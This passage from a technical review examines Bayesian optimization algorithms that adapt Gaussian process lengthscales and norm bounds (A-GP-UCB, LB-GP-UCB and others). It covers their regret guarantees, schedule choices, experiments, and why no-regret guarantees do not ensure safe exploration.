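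He also remarked that any estimate of the norm from data must sometimes fail, because the function may have a spike where nobody has measured yet. The same is true of any estimate of the lengthscale. An algorithm therefore can't have a guarantee for every function if it shortens its lengthscale only after the data show that it is too long.

### Wang and de Freitas: shrink when the model is overconfident

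*Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters* (Wang and de Freitas, 2014) extended Bull's analysis to noisy measurements. Its algorithm also uses expected improvement. The user sets a lower and an upper limit on the lengthscale of each input, and the algorithm may fit the lengthscales within those limits by any method, such as maximum likelihood.

The algorithm lowers the upper limits when the model looks overconfident. In each round, it compares the model's variance at the chosen input with the noise variance of the measurements. If the model's variance is smaller five times in a row, the optimizer has been returning to regions that are already well explored. The algorithm then multiplies the largest upper limit by a fixed factor, such as one half, and lowers any other upper limit above the result to that value. Upper limits of 1 and 0.3 would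 become 0.5 and 0.3, and after another five such picks both would be 0.25. No upper limit can fall below the lower limit for the same input variable.

They tested it on a function over the interval from 0 to 1, with a broad bump of height 2 at 0.1 and a narrow bump of height 4 at 0.9. The lengthscale is 0.1 for the broad bump and 0.01 for the narrow one, which is above half its height on only about 2.4 per cent of the interval. Expected improvement with lengthscales sampled from their posterior became too confident and had not converged after 60 evaluations, unless it hit the narrow bump by chance. Maximum likelihood did no better. The algorithm with shrinking limits found the narrow bump, because lowering the limits widened its confidence intervals again. They built this single simulation to make their point, but it fairly illustrates the failure that the theory describes.

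Unlike the theory of GP-UCB, the theorem doesn't require the user to know the function's norm. It does require a lower limit on the lengthscale, and the regret bound uses the information gain at that limit even if the algorithm never reaches it. For a squared exponential kernel, a lower limit ten times shorter than necessary multiplies the bound on the information gain by 10 with one input and by 1,000 with three. Wang and de Freitas advise a conservative lower limit when little is known, but that is when a short limit loosens the bound most. Ziomek and colleagues judge the bound to be no better than that of a naive algorithm that always uses the shortest lengthscale.

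### A-GP-UCB: shrink on a schedule

Berkenkamp and colleagues removed the need for a lower limit by letting the lengthscale fall forever. A-GP-UCB, short for adaptive GP-UCB, needs an initial lengthscale ℓ0, an initial norm bound B0 and two growth functions, g(t) and b(t), which start at 1 and never decrease. Round t then goes as follows:

1. Set the lengthscale to ℓ = ℓ0/g(t). With several inputs, divide every lengthscale by the same g(t).
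2. Set the norm bound to b(t) · g(t)^d · B0, where d is the number of inputs.
3. Refit the GP to all the data so far with the new lengthscale, and compute β from the new lengthscale and norm bound.
4. Try the input with the highest upper bound, as in GP-UCB, and record the result.

In the norm bound, the factor g(t)^d compensates for the increase in the function's norm as the lengthscale shrinks, and the factor b(t) covers the possibility that B0 was too small to begin with.

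In the example with two readings of 0.5, halving the lengthscale from 1 to 0.5 raises the upper bound between them from 0.60 to 0.90, even if β stays at 2. This exceeds the 0.7 the optimizer had settled for, so it would now sample there. The lengthscale shrinks regardless of the measurements. This widens the intervals everywhere except close to the data, so every neglected region eventually becomes worth sampling again.

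### Bull's inequality

The factor g(t)^d comes from an inequality that Bull proved for a family of kernels that includes the squared exponential and the Matérn. If a function has a finite norm under the lengthscales ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d, it also has one under any shorter lengthscales ℓ′₁, …, ℓ′_d, and

(norm under ℓ′)² ≤ (ℓ₁/ℓ′₁) · … · (ℓ_d/ℓ′_d) · (norm under ℓ)².

The proof uses the kernel's spectral density, which gives the amount of each frequency in the kernel. Dividing all the lengthscales by g stretches the density by a factor of g along each frequency axis and lowers its height by a factor of g^d. For these kernels the density never rises with frequency, so the stretching alone never lowers its value at any frequency, and the new density is at least 1/g^d times the old one everywhere. The squared norm is an integral with the density in the denominator, so it grows by at most a factor of g^d.

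Because the inequality bounds the squared norm, the norm itself grows by a factor of at most g^(d/2). A-GP-UCB multiplies its norm bound by g^d, which is valid but larger than necessary. With three inputs and a lengthscale ten times shorter, g^(d/2) is about 32, while g^d is 1,000. Ziomek and colleagues use the smaller exponent, d/2. The norm often grows by less than either factor. For the example function from the earlier sections, shortening the lengthscale from 0.2 to 0.05 multiplies the norm by only 1.37, compared with the inequality's limit of 2 and the factor of 4 used by A-GP-UCB.

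### The proof in two phases

Let ℓ* be the longest lengthscale at which the guarantee holds for this function, and let B be the function's norm at that lengthscale. The proof splits the run at round t0, when g(t) has reached ℓ0/ℓ*, so the lengthscale is short enough, and b(t) has reached B/B0, so the norm bound is large enough.

Before t0 the confidence intervals may be wrong, and the proof makes no use of them. It relies only on the fact that a function with norm B has values between −B and B when the kernel has prior variance 1. The regret of one round is then at most 2B, and the whole first phase costs at most 2B · t0. This is a fixed number, however large, and its share of the average regret vanishes as the run gets longer. (In safe exploration, by contrast, a single one of these rounds could destroy the machine.)

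After t0 the function satisfies the model's assumptions, and by Bull's inequality it continues to satisfy them however much shorter the lengthscale gets. The usual regret bound for GP-UCB now applies. It uses the last and shortest lengthscale for the whole run. Together the two phases give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ 2B · t0 + C √T (B_T √γ_T + γ_T),

where B_T is the norm bound in round T, γ_T is the information gain under the lengthscale of round T, and C depends on the noise.

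Faster-growing growth functions shorten the first phase, but they also increase B_T and γ_T, which makes exploration in the second phase less efficient. The algorithm can't stop shrinking the lengthscale at ℓ* because it can't detect when it has reached it.

### How fast the lengthscale may shrink

The second part of the bound has to grow more slowly than T, or the guarantee is empty. Whether it does depends on how the information gain grows. The rate of (ln T)^(d+1) given earlier for the squared exponential kernel, which *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) still uses, holds for a fixed lengthscale. Berkenkamp and colleagues showed that shrinking the lengthscale multiplies it by g^d:

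γ_T is of order g(T)^d (ln T)^(d+1).

As the lengthscale ℓ shrinks, the number of nearly unrelated patches that fit into a d-dimensional domain grows like 1/ℓ^d, and the model has to learn each patch separately.

Inserting this and the norm bound b(T) g(T)^d B0 into the second part of the regret bound gives two terms:

b(T) g(T)^(3d/2) √(T (ln T)^(d+1)) and g(T)^d √T (ln T)^(d+1).

Now let g(t) = t^a, and let b be constant or grow more slowly than any power of t, as a logarithm does. Leaving out logarithms, the first term grows like T^(1/2 + 3da/2) and the second like T^(1/2 + da). Both exponents must be below 1. The first requires a < 1/(3d) and the second only a < 1/(2d), so the limit is

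a < 1/(3d).

The exponent a can be almost 1/3 with one input, 1/6 with two, and 1/12 with four. Part of this restriction comes from the loose norm bound. If the algorithm multiplied the norm bound by g^(d/2), as Bull's inequality allows, the first term would contain g^d instead of g^(3d/2), and any a below 1/(2d) would work. A logarithmic schedule, g(t) = ln t, satisfies the condition for any number of inputs.

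Matérn kernels leave less room. Berkenkamp and colleagues bounded their information gain by a multiple of

g(T)^(2ν+d) T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) ln T.

In their regret bound for these kernels, the term that comes from γ_T alone contains g(T)^(ν+d), but substituting their own information gain gives g(T)^(2ν+d). The difference matters little now, because Ziomek and colleagues used a newer result to derive a better rate, g(T)^d T^(d/(2ν+d)) times a logarithm. For the Matérn 3/2 kernel with one input and a constant b, the older information gain allows exponents only up to 1/40, while the newer one allows any exponent below 1/4.

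With two inputs, the limit for Matérn 3/2 falls to 1/20 even with the better rate. With three or more, no growing schedule works. The bound then grows at least as fast as T even with a fixed and correct lengthscale, because √T γ_T is sublinear only when d is smaller than 2ν, which is 3 for this kernel. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a controller with three gains under Matérn 3/2, the kernel used most often in safe exploration.

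This may be a weakness of the proof more than of the algorithm. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proved that GP-UCB has regret of order √T, up to logarithms, for Matérn kernels that are smooth enough. But the result is for functions drawn from a GP that the user knows, and users of A-GP-UCB don't have that knowledge.

### How long the first phase lasts

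The theorem's first phase ends when g(t) reaches the factor by which the initial guess was too long. For two schedules that a user might choose with one input and a squared exponential kernel, and a norm bound that is large enough from the start, this takes the following number of rounds:

| Initial lengthscale too long by a factor of | g(t) = ln t | g(t) = t^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 148 | 625 |
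| 10 | 22,026 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 485 million | 160,000 |

The logarithm shrinks the lengthscale faster at first, and the power overtakes it when the lengthscale is about 8.6 times shorter than at the start. Over 100 rounds, which is a long run for experiments on hardware, the logarithm divides the lengthscale by 4.6 and the power divides it by 3.2. If the initial guess was too long by more than that factor, the theorem guarantees only that the run's regret is at most 2B per round.

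With more inputs, the lengthscale must shrink more slowly. For two inputs, the exponent must be below 1/6, so the schedule t^(1/4) is too fast. Correcting an initial guess that is ten times too long then takes more than a million rounds with two inputs and more than a billion with three, whichever permitted exponent is used. The tighter norm bound would lower these figures to 10,000 and a million. The logarithmic schedule still takes 22,026 rounds in both cases.

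The guarantee becomes useful only well after t0. With B = 2, total regret over the first phase of 22,026 rounds could reach about 88,000. It would then take about 880,000 rounds for the first phase to contribute less than 0.1 to the average regret.

These are worst cases, and the intervals can become valid much sooner. For the example function, with ℓ0 = 1, B0 = 2 and a constant b, the longest lengthscale at which the function's norm is at most 2 is 0.234, which the logarithmic schedule reaches in round 72. But the algorithm also raises its norm bound as it shrinks the lengthscale. By round 35, the lengthscale is 0.281 and the bound is 7.1, while the function's norm at that lengthscale is about 4.6, so the model's assumptions already hold.

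For Matérn kernels this effect is far stronger, because a lengthscale that is m times too long raises the norm by at most m^ν. Suppose that ℓ0 is ten times too long, B0 is right for the true lengthscale, and the kernel is Matérn 3/2 with one input. When g(t) reaches about 4, the lengthscale is still 2.5 times too long and the norm may be 4 times larger than under the true lengthscale, but the norm bound has also grown by a factor of 4. With the logarithmic schedule, the intervals are therefore valid from round 54 instead of round 22,026. The loose factor g^d helps here, because if the norm bound grew only as g^(d/2), the intervals would not be valid until round 277.

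An optimizer can also find the best input while its intervals are still wrong elsewhere. Good results in a few dozen trials are therefore quite possible, but the theorem does not explain them.

### Choosing the schedule

The user must choose the theorem's g and b, but few people have an intuition for how fast a lengthscale should fall. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest starting from the regret. The user chooses a reference regret, the total shortfall they would accept after t rounds, which must grow more slowly than t. The schedule then enlarges the class of functions as far as it can while keeping the regret from the second phase at the reference level.

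For the squared exponential kernel with a constant b, one can work out roughly what this does. If the reference regret is t^p, setting the larger term of the bound equal to it gives g(t) = t^a with

a = (2p − 1)/(3d),

again without logarithms and constants. With one input, a reference regret of t^0.9 gives an exponent of 0.27, and it takes about 5,600 rounds to correct a guess that was ten times too long. A user who demands a reference regret of t^0.7 gets an exponent of 0.13 and has to wait more than 30 million rounds. As p approaches 1, the exponent approaches the limit of 1/(3d).

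The reference regret covers only the second phase, and the user can't predict from the rule how long the first phase will last, because that depends on the unknown ℓ*. The rule does clarify the user's choice, which is how much extra exploration to accept later in exchange for earlier protection against a bad initial guess.

Ziomek and colleagues ran A-GP-UCB for 250 steps on the Michalewicz function, a standard five-input test problem that is much rougher in some places than in others. They tried growth functions of the form t^a with exponents of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the final result was very sensitive to the exponent. The theory doesn't guarantee convergence for any of the three. They used a Matérn 5/2 kernel, for which d = 5 equals 2ν, so the regret bound isn't sublinear for any schedule. Even with a squared exponential kernel, the exponent would have to be below 1/15. People who use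 the algorithm seem to prefer a schedule that shrinks the lengthscale noticeably within a realistic number of trials, even though it gives up the guarantee.

A fixed schedule also keeps shrinking a lengthscale that was right at the start. Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters*, describe the schedule as independent of the data and over-exploratory. Algorithms developed after the fixed schedule address this problem by keeping longer lengthscales available.

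### Combining the schedule with fitted lengthscales

Data from a region where the function varies slowly can make a fitted lengthscale too long, but the fit still contains useful information, especially about which inputs matter. Berkenkamp and colleagues offer two ways to use this information without losing the convergence guarantee.

The first is to divide the fitted lengthscale by g(t). If the fit is too long by some factor, g(t) eventually compensates. But the algorithm also shrinks a lengthscale that was already right, so it explores more than it needs to from the start.

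The second is the falling ceiling, which uses the smaller of the fitted lengthscale and ℓ0/g(t) for each input. If ℓ0 = 1 and g(t) = ln t, the ceiling is 0.22 in round 100. The algorithm then lowers a fitted lengthscale of 0.8 to 0.22 but keeps one of 0.15, which dividing by g(t) would have reduced to 0.03. As long as the fitted lengthscales are below the ceiling, the algorithm behaves like ordinary Bayesian optimization with fitted lengthscales.

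The two methods also respond differently to extreme estimates. A run of identical readings can make the maximum likelihood estimate infinite, and dividing it by g(t) leaves it infinite, so the first method needs an upper limit on the fit. The second method's ceiling already provides one. Both methods need protection against estimates that collapse towards zero, which would make the information gain grow too fast for the regret bound to hold.

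### Three experiments

Berkenkamp and colleagues first ran the one-bump test described earlier. Optimizers that estimated the lengthscale from the data got stuck on the straight part, but A-GP-UCB kept exploring and found the bump.

Ziomek and colleagues later repeated this test with a Matérn 5/2 kernel, 20 runs and three initial measurements per run. Maximum likelihood and posterior sampling again got stuck, while A-GP-UCB quickly found the optimum. The experiment used g(t) = √t with a minimum value, which grows faster than the theorem allows even with one input variable. The result convincingly demonstrates the mechanism, but on a function designed to mislead the fit.

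In the second experiment the lengthscale was right and only the norm bound was wrong. Functions drawn from a GP have infinite norm, so Berkenkamp and colleagues sampled GP values on a finite grid and interpolated between them with the kernel, which gives test functions of finite norm. They scaled these functions to a norm of B = 4 but gave the algorithms an initial bound of B0 = 0.25. GP-UCB kept that bound, so its β was too small and it failed to converge. A-GP-UCB raised the bound over time and reached the global optimum.

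The norm bound was 16 times too small, and b(t) = ln t would take almost 9 million rounds to correct it. Success in an experiment of ordinary length therefore means that the schedule was faster, that the optimizer found the maximum before its intervals were valid, or both. The experiment also shows that an optimizer that underestimates the norm can get stuck even with a good lengthscale, so the two errors are separate.

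The third experiment was the image-classifier task mentioned earlier, in which the batch size and the dropout rate hardly mattered. The classifier was a logistic regression on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The other two inputs were the learning rate and the strength of regularization, and the aim was a low validation error. All the algorithms found settings close to the best, so A-GP-UCB didn't need shorter lengthscales to avoid getting stuck at worse ones. It explored too much because it shortened all four lengthscales. For a squared exponential kernel, shortening four lengthscales by a factor of 3 multiplies the bound on the information gain by 81, while shortening only the two that matter would multiply it by 9.

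Capping the fitted lengthscales at a limit that shrinks over time avoided most of this performance loss. This version performed about as well as ordinary optimization with fitted lengthscales and kept the convergence guarantee. It is probably the most sensible variant for a user who can tolerate bad trials, because it loses little performance when the fit is good and eventually recovers when the fitted lengthscales are too long.

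## Keeping several lengthscales in play

A-GP-UCB keeps shrinking its lengthscale past the right value, so it explores too much. Ziomek and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm never returning to a longer lengthscale. Their algorithm, LB-GP-UCB (LB for lengthscale balancing), also adds shorter lengthscales on a schedule, but it keeps the longer ones and drops a lengthscale only if its results are worse than they could be if that lengthscale were well-specified.

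### How regret balancing picks a lengthscale

One can think of GP-UCB with a particular lengthscale as one optimizer, and of a master algorithm that decides which optimizer chooses the next trial. Several such master algorithms already existed, but they get worse as the number of optimizers grows, and a lengthscale can take infinitely many values. Ziomek and colleagues adapted a scheme called regret balancing with elimination, which Pacchiano and colleagues published in 2020. It gives each optimizer a suspected regret bound, a limit on its total regret that holds if its lengthscale is well-specified and may fail otherwise. For a lengthscale ℓ that has been in use for n rounds, this is the usual GP-UCB bound, up to a constant:

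R_ℓ(n) = √n (B_ℓ √γₙ + γₙ).

The norm bound B_ℓ and the information gain γₙ both belong to that lengthscale, and both grow as it gets shorter.

The candidate lengthscales are ℓ0 · e^(−i/d) for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where d is the number of inputs. The algorithm starts with ℓ0 alone, and each round goes as follows:

1. Choose the candidate for which R_ℓ(n + 1) is smallest, where n is the number of rounds that candidate has had so far.
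2. Fit the GP with this lengthscale to all the data, including measurements that other candidates chose, and try the input with the highest upper bound.
3. If every current candidate has had at least one round, compare their average results and eliminate those that are too far behind.
4. Add the next shorter candidate if ℓ0/g(t) has fallen to its value.

A candidate's bound rises each time the algorithm uses that candidate, so the algorithm also tries the shorter ones. It fits only one GP per round, so it needs little computation. In Ziomek and colleagues' tests, it took about as long as A-GP-UCB.

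### When a lengthscale is eliminated

The elimination test uses the average of the measured values over the rounds in which a candidate chose the input. Noise can shift an average over n rounds by up to about √(ξ/n), where ξ is proportional to the noise variance and grows slowly with the number of rounds. The algorithm eliminates a candidate if

its average + √(ξ/n) + its average 2βσ < another candidate's average − √(ξ/n′),

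where n′ is the number of rounds the other candidate has had. If the lengthscale on the left is well-specified, its regret in any round is at most 2βσ, so the left side is at least as high as the maximum of f. The right side can't exceed that maximum, whichever lengthscale it comes from. A well-specified candidate therefore passes every test, with high probability, and stays for the rest of the run.

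In the earlier example, the optimizer settled at a value of 0.7 and missed a narrow peak of height 2. Suppose that by round 1,000 the algorithm has used a lengthscale of 1 for 865 rounds, with an average reading of 0.7 and an average 2βσ of 0.3. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, four candidates and a 5 per cent error probability, ξ is about 0.37, so the left side is 1.02. If a lengthscale of 0.05 has been used for two rounds, both near the peak, with an average reading of 1.8, the right side is 1.37 and the algorithm eliminates the longer lengthscale. If those two readings were instead 0.5 and 2, the right side would be 0.82 and the algorithm would keep both lengthscales.

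Sharing the data helps even then, because the model with a lengthscale of 1 is now also fitted to the reading of 2. It smooths the peak down to a prediction of about 1.14, but this is still above 0.7, so the algorithm will also start to sample there when it uses the longer lengthscale. The test may then never eliminate this lengthscale, although its confidence intervals are wrong. The test compares rewards, so a lengthscale that survives is not necessarily well-specified.

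The preprint's pseudocode appears to contain three errors that an implementation should correct. First, the inequality for adding a candidate is reversed. In the text, ℓ0/g(t) is a falling lower limit on the candidates, but the pseudocode adds the next candidate if it is at or below that limit. This is true from the first round, so with one input and g(t) = √t, the shortest candidate would be less than a billionth of ℓ0 after 20 rounds. Second, the counter starts one too high and skips the first shorter candidate. Third, the elimination rule subtracts the noise allowance on both sides, but the proof requires adding it on the left. This third error matters most for short lengthscales that have had only a few rounds, because their noise allowance is large.

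### An example with four candidates

Suppose there is one input, with ℓ0 = 1 and ℓ* = 0.1. The first four candidates are 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, and of these only the last is well-specified. The table lists when each candidate enters under two schedules, and its approximate share of the rounds in a long run if the algorithm eliminates none of them.

| Candidate | Enters when g(t) reaches | Round if g(t) = √t | Round if g(t) = t | Share of rounds |
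|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 86.5% |
| 0.368 | 2.7 | 8 | 3 | 11.7% |
| 0.135 | 7.4 | 55 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 0.050 | 20.1 | 404 | 21 | 0.2% |

A-GP-UCB would reach a well-specified lengthscale sooner under √t, in round 100, because its lengthscale isn't restricted to a list of candidates. But LB-GP-UCB overshoots ℓ* by a limited amount. For the squared exponential kernel, the regret bound is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ^d, so spacing the candidates by a factor of e^(−1/d) raises the bound by a factor of about e from one candidate to the next, whatever the number of inputs d. The bound for the first well-specified candidate is therefore at most about e times the bound for ℓ*.

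The same proportionality determines how the rounds are shared. If R_ℓ(n) grows like √n/ℓ^d, the bounds stay equal when n is proportional to ℓ^(2d), so each candidate gets about 1/7.4 as many rounds as the next longer one. The shares are more even early in a run, because a few measurements provide about the same information under any lengthscale.

In the long run, the only well-specified candidate is used in about one round in 470. This is acceptable in ordinary optimization, because the longer lengthscales stay in use only while their rewards remain competitive. It would be bad for safe exploration, because most trials would depend on the lengthscale most likely to be overconfident.

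### The regret bound and its logarithm

Let R*(T) be the regret bound of GP-UCB with the optimal lengthscale ℓ*, and let B be the norm bound that goes with it. Ziomek and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret of LB-GP-UCB after T rounds is of order

(t0 + ι) B + (R*(T) + √(Tξ)) · ((ℓ0/ℓ*)^d · d ln(ℓ0/ℓ*) + ι), where ι = d ln g(T).

The proof splits the run into three kinds of rounds:

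- Before round t0 no candidate is well-specified, and each round can cost up to 2B.
- A round in which the algorithm eliminates a candidate can also cost up to 2B, but there can't be more of these than there are candidates.
- In all other rounds, the surviving candidates have passed the comparison with a well-specified one, so their average reward can't be far below what that one earned.

The logarithm comes from the number of candidate lengthscales. Each is shorter than the last by a factor of e^(1/d), so about d ln g(T) of them fit between ℓ0 and ℓ0/g(T). If g(T) = 100, this is about 5 with one input and 23 with five. A-GP-UCB uses the lengthscale ℓ0/g(T), and its regret bound grows in proportion to g(T)^d, which is 100 with one input and 10 billion with five. Compared with the bound for an optimizer that knows ℓ*, the bound is worse by a factor of order d ln g(T) for LB-GP-UCB and g(T)^d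 for A-GP-UCB.

This comparison leaves out the term (ℓ0/ℓ*)^d · d ln(ℓ0/ℓ*) because it does not grow with T. The term reflects how rarely the balancing rule may use the well-specified candidate. In the example it equals 10 ln 10, or about 23. With g(t) = √t, the logarithmic term ι is only 3.5 after 1,000 rounds and does not reach 23 until round 10²⁰. With five input dimensions and the same error in ℓ0, the omitted term is more than a million. For any run of realistic length, the bound therefore depends far more on the error in ℓ0 than on ι.

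A fast schedule does little harm, because squaring g(t) only doubles ι. With a squared exponential kernel, LB-GP-UCB is no-regret if g(t) is any power of t, while the proof for A-GP-UCB needs an exponent below 1/(3d). Setting g(t) = t would make the candidate lengthscale 0.050 available in round 21.

The printed theorem appears to have another slip in its definition of t0, the round when g(t) reaches e^(−1/d) · ℓ0/ℓ*. In the example this threshold is 3.7, which g(t) reaches well before the lengthscale 0.050 enters. With e^(1/d) instead, the threshold is 27, which g(t) reaches after 0.050 has entered.

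### When the norm is unknown too

The theorem assumes that the user knows how large the norm bound must be. Ziomek and colleagues remove this assumption with a second algorithm, LNB-GP-UCB, which balances pairs of a lengthscale and a norm bound. The candidate norm bounds start at an initial guess and grow by a factor of e each time, and a second growth function, b(t), sets the pace. The algorithm treats each pair as a separate optimizer and keeps the same balancing and elimination rules.

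If the initial norm bound is 16 times too small, the third increase makes it large enough, since e³ is about 20. The four norm bounds and the four lengthscales from the example give 16 pairs. The number of pairs grows like d ln g(T) · ln b(T), and the regret bound is larger than that of an optimizer that knows both values by the same factor. For A-GP-UCB, the corresponding factor is b(T) g(T)^d.

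The constant again grows faster than you might expect from the logarithms. The error in the norm bound multiplies it by 16 and the number of candidates multiplies it by another ln 16, which raises it from 23 to about 1,000. The experiments tested only LB-GP-UCB, so it is unclear how well the balancing works with so many pairs.

### Experiments

Ziomek and colleagues compared LB-GP-UCB with three alternatives. One refitted the lengthscale by maximum likelihood after every measurement. Another averaged over lengthscales sampled from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The third was A-GP-UCB. All used a Matérn 5/2 kernel with a single lengthscale for all inputs.

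The two materials tasks come from earlier laboratory studies, one on mechanical design (CrossedBarrel) and one on nanoparticle synthesis (AGNP). In such problems, good settings often occupy a tiny part of the range.

| Task | Inputs | Runs | Maximum likelihood and MCMC | A-GP-UCB | LB-GP-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bump function | 1 | 20 | Stuck at a local optimum | Found the optimum, with more total regret than LB-GP-UCB | Found the optimum |
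| Michalewicz | 5 | 10 | Worse than LB-GP-UCB | Worse than LB-GP-UCB | Best on total regret and on best value found |
| CrossedBarrel | 4 | 10 | Stuck at a suboptimal setting | Struggled | Good on both measures |
| AGNP | 5 | 20 | Stuck at a suboptimal setting | Found good settings quickly | Good on both measures |

On the Michalewicz function, the researchers also checked whether the algorithms used sensible lengthscales. To estimate how fast the function varies near its maximum, they sampled 10,000 inputs and fitted a lengthscale to the 1 per cent with the highest values. LB-GP-UCB mostly chose lengthscales close to the fitted one. Maximum likelihood chose longer ones, and A-GP-UCB shorter ones.

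A-GP-UCB's results on this same problem depended heavily on the exponent of the growth function. By round 250, exponents of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 divide its lengthscale by about 4, 16 and 63. LB-GP-UCB chose similar lengthscales with all three exponents and consistently found good values. With five inputs and the spacing e^(−1/5), the exponents would give it about 7, 14 and 21 candidate lengthscales, and the extra ones are short lengthscales that it rarely uses.

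The main experiments used the schedule √t for both algorithms, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. But √t grows too fast for A-GP-UCB's convergence proof to apply, whatever the number of inputs, so these experiments don't show how A-GP-UCB performs with a schedule for which it has a guarantee. On the two tasks with five inputs, LB-GP-UCB has no useful guarantee either, because the regret bound for a Matérn 5/2 kernel isn't sublinear.

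The schedule also had a minimum value, high enough to provide at least five candidates from the start. With one input and candidates spaced by a factor of e, the fifth is 55 times shorter than ℓ0, and √t takes almost 3,000 rounds to reach 55. With that spacing, A-GP-UCB would have used one very short lengthscale for the whole run on the one-bump function. But one version of the preprint spaces the candidates for Matérn kernels more closely, by a factor of e^(1/(d + 2ν)). The fifth is then only about half of ℓ0, and the minimum hardly matters.

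These results are good evidence that balancing helps when a fitted lengthscale is misleading. They are weaker evidence that it helps on ordinary problems, because the one-bump and Michalewicz functions are known to produce misleading fits, and the two materials tasks have narrow optima that a fit can easily miss. The comparison also omits the falling ceiling that Berkenkamp and colleagues proposed, which might have avoided much of A-GP-UCB's extra exploration.

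In the experiments, ℓ0 came from a maximum likelihood fit to the first measurements, usually ten. The theory requires ℓ0 to be at least ℓ*, and a fit to ten points can't ensure that. If the fit came out too short, LB-GP-UCB would explore too much for the whole run, because it never adds a candidate longer than ℓ0.

### Limits of the method

LB-GP-UCB uses the same lengthscale for every input because its balancing rule needs a regret bound for each candidate, and Ziomek and colleagues know of no information-gain bounds that allow a separate lengthscale per input. For the image classifier with two unimportant settings, the algorithm would have to shorten all four lengthscales together, as plain A-GP-UCB does.

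They expect the extension to be easy once such bounds exist, but the number of combinations would still be a problem. Five candidates for each of four inputs give 625 combinations, and the algorithm can't eliminate any until each one in play has had a round. That would take more trials than is practical in most hardware experiments.

The method also requires a known noise level. If two readings at inputs 0.05 apart differ by 0.5, the difference could come from a lengthscale of 0.05, or from a lengthscale of 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.35. Repeating a measurement at the same input would help to tell these explanations apart, but Ziomek and colleagues describe handling unknown kernel hyperparameters and an unknown noise level together as an open problem.

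The user must also choose the right family of kernels, including the smoothness ν of a Matérn kernel. Ziomek and colleagues cite Liu and Singh, who in 2023 proved a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm that is not given this smoothness.

### Later algorithms

More recently, Sandberg and Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, study two algorithms that choose among whole GP priors instead of lengthscales alone. Both use Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the GP posterior and tries the input where that function is highest. PE-GP-TS eliminates priors that predict the measurements poorly. HP-GP-TS draws a prior at random, then draws a function from that prior's posterior. Sandberg and Chehreghani prove that the regret of HP-GP-TS grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and report that both algorithms did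 well on synthetic and real data.

Testing a prior by its predictions can reject an overconfident lengthscale after a few readings far outside its intervals, whereas LB-GP-UCB can keep that lengthscale as long as it yields good rewards. But neither test can detect an error in a region without measurements. Fitting the lengthscale has the same weakness, and *No-regret Bayesian Optimisation With Unknown Hyperparameters Of Any Type* notes that the statistical guarantees for maximum likelihood hold only if the measured inputs fill the space uniformly, which an optimizer's inputs do not.

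Input warping lets the effective lengthscale vary across the input range, which suits functions that are smooth in one region and rough in another. It stretches some parts of the range and compresses others before applying the kernel. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Finite-Library Input-Warped Kernels* (2026) applies the no-regret approach to a finite set of warped kernels.

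## Keeping exploration safe when the lengthscale may be wrong

A-GP-UCB guarantees that the average regret tends to zero, but three papers on safe learning point out that it does not keep trials safe. Capone and colleagues write that gradually shrinking the lengthscale is not useful in safety-critical settings, where the posterior variance determines which risks to take and depends strongly on the hyperparameters. Fiedler and colleagues warn that such schemes might try unsafe inputs. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, add that there is no guarantee of when the model will contain the true function.

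### Why no-regret does not mean safe

In the convergence proof for A-GP-UCB, early rounds with invalid confidence intervals do not matter because their effect on the average becomes negligible over a long run. Safe exploration cannot rely on this averaging. Berkenkamp and colleagues require the constraints to hold with high probability over the entire sequence of experiments, so one unsafe trial in the early rounds is a failure, however well the algorithm performs afterwards.

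In the example function with an assumed lengthscale of 1, the right edge of the first certified safe set is at 0.472, where the function's true value is −0.94. A trial there has a regret of about 2.1, which adds only 0.002 to the average over 1,000 rounds. On a real machine, the same trial could cause damage that ends the experiment.

The number of dangerous rounds depends on how far the initial lengthscale is above ℓ*, which the user doesn't know. If the initial lengthscale is five times too long, the first phase can last 148 rounds under a logarithmic schedule. Repeating a known safe input while the lengthscale shrinks is a slow way of starting with a shorter one, because the schedule doesn't depend on the data. The user still can't tell when the lengthscale is short enough.

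A lengthscale that is too long makes the confidence intervals too narrow, so an optimizer ignores regions it should try because its upper bounds are too low, and a safe explorer enters regions it should avoid because its lower bounds are too high. Shortening the lengthscale widens the intervals and corrects both errors, making the optimizer explore more and the safe explorer less. But the schedule starts with a long lengthscale, which is dangerous for a safe explorer, and it doesn't stop at the right value.

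Suppose a safe explorer used this schedule on the example function, with ℓ0 = 1, B0 = 2, g(t) = ln t and noise-free readings. Its steps would be too long at first and shorter than necessary later. By round 100, the lengthscale would be 0.217 and β would be 9.2, so the certified radius around a reading of 1 would be 0.024, about a quarter of the 0.094 that the true lengthscale and β = 2 allow.

### Shortening the lengthscale does not withdraw old certifications

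In the original SafeOpt, a user who suspects during a run that the lengthscale is too long cannot fix the problem just by shortening it. As Fiedler and colleagues describe the algorithm, it intersects each new confidence interval with all earlier ones for the same input, and it never removes inputs from the certified safe set. Both rules are sensible if every interval is valid, because the true value then lies in all of them. But if the early intervals were too narrow, intersecting them with a wider new one still gives an interval that is too narrow. This is an inference from the definitions. Fiedler and colleagues did not test it, and they exclude hyperparameter changes during a run from their analysis.

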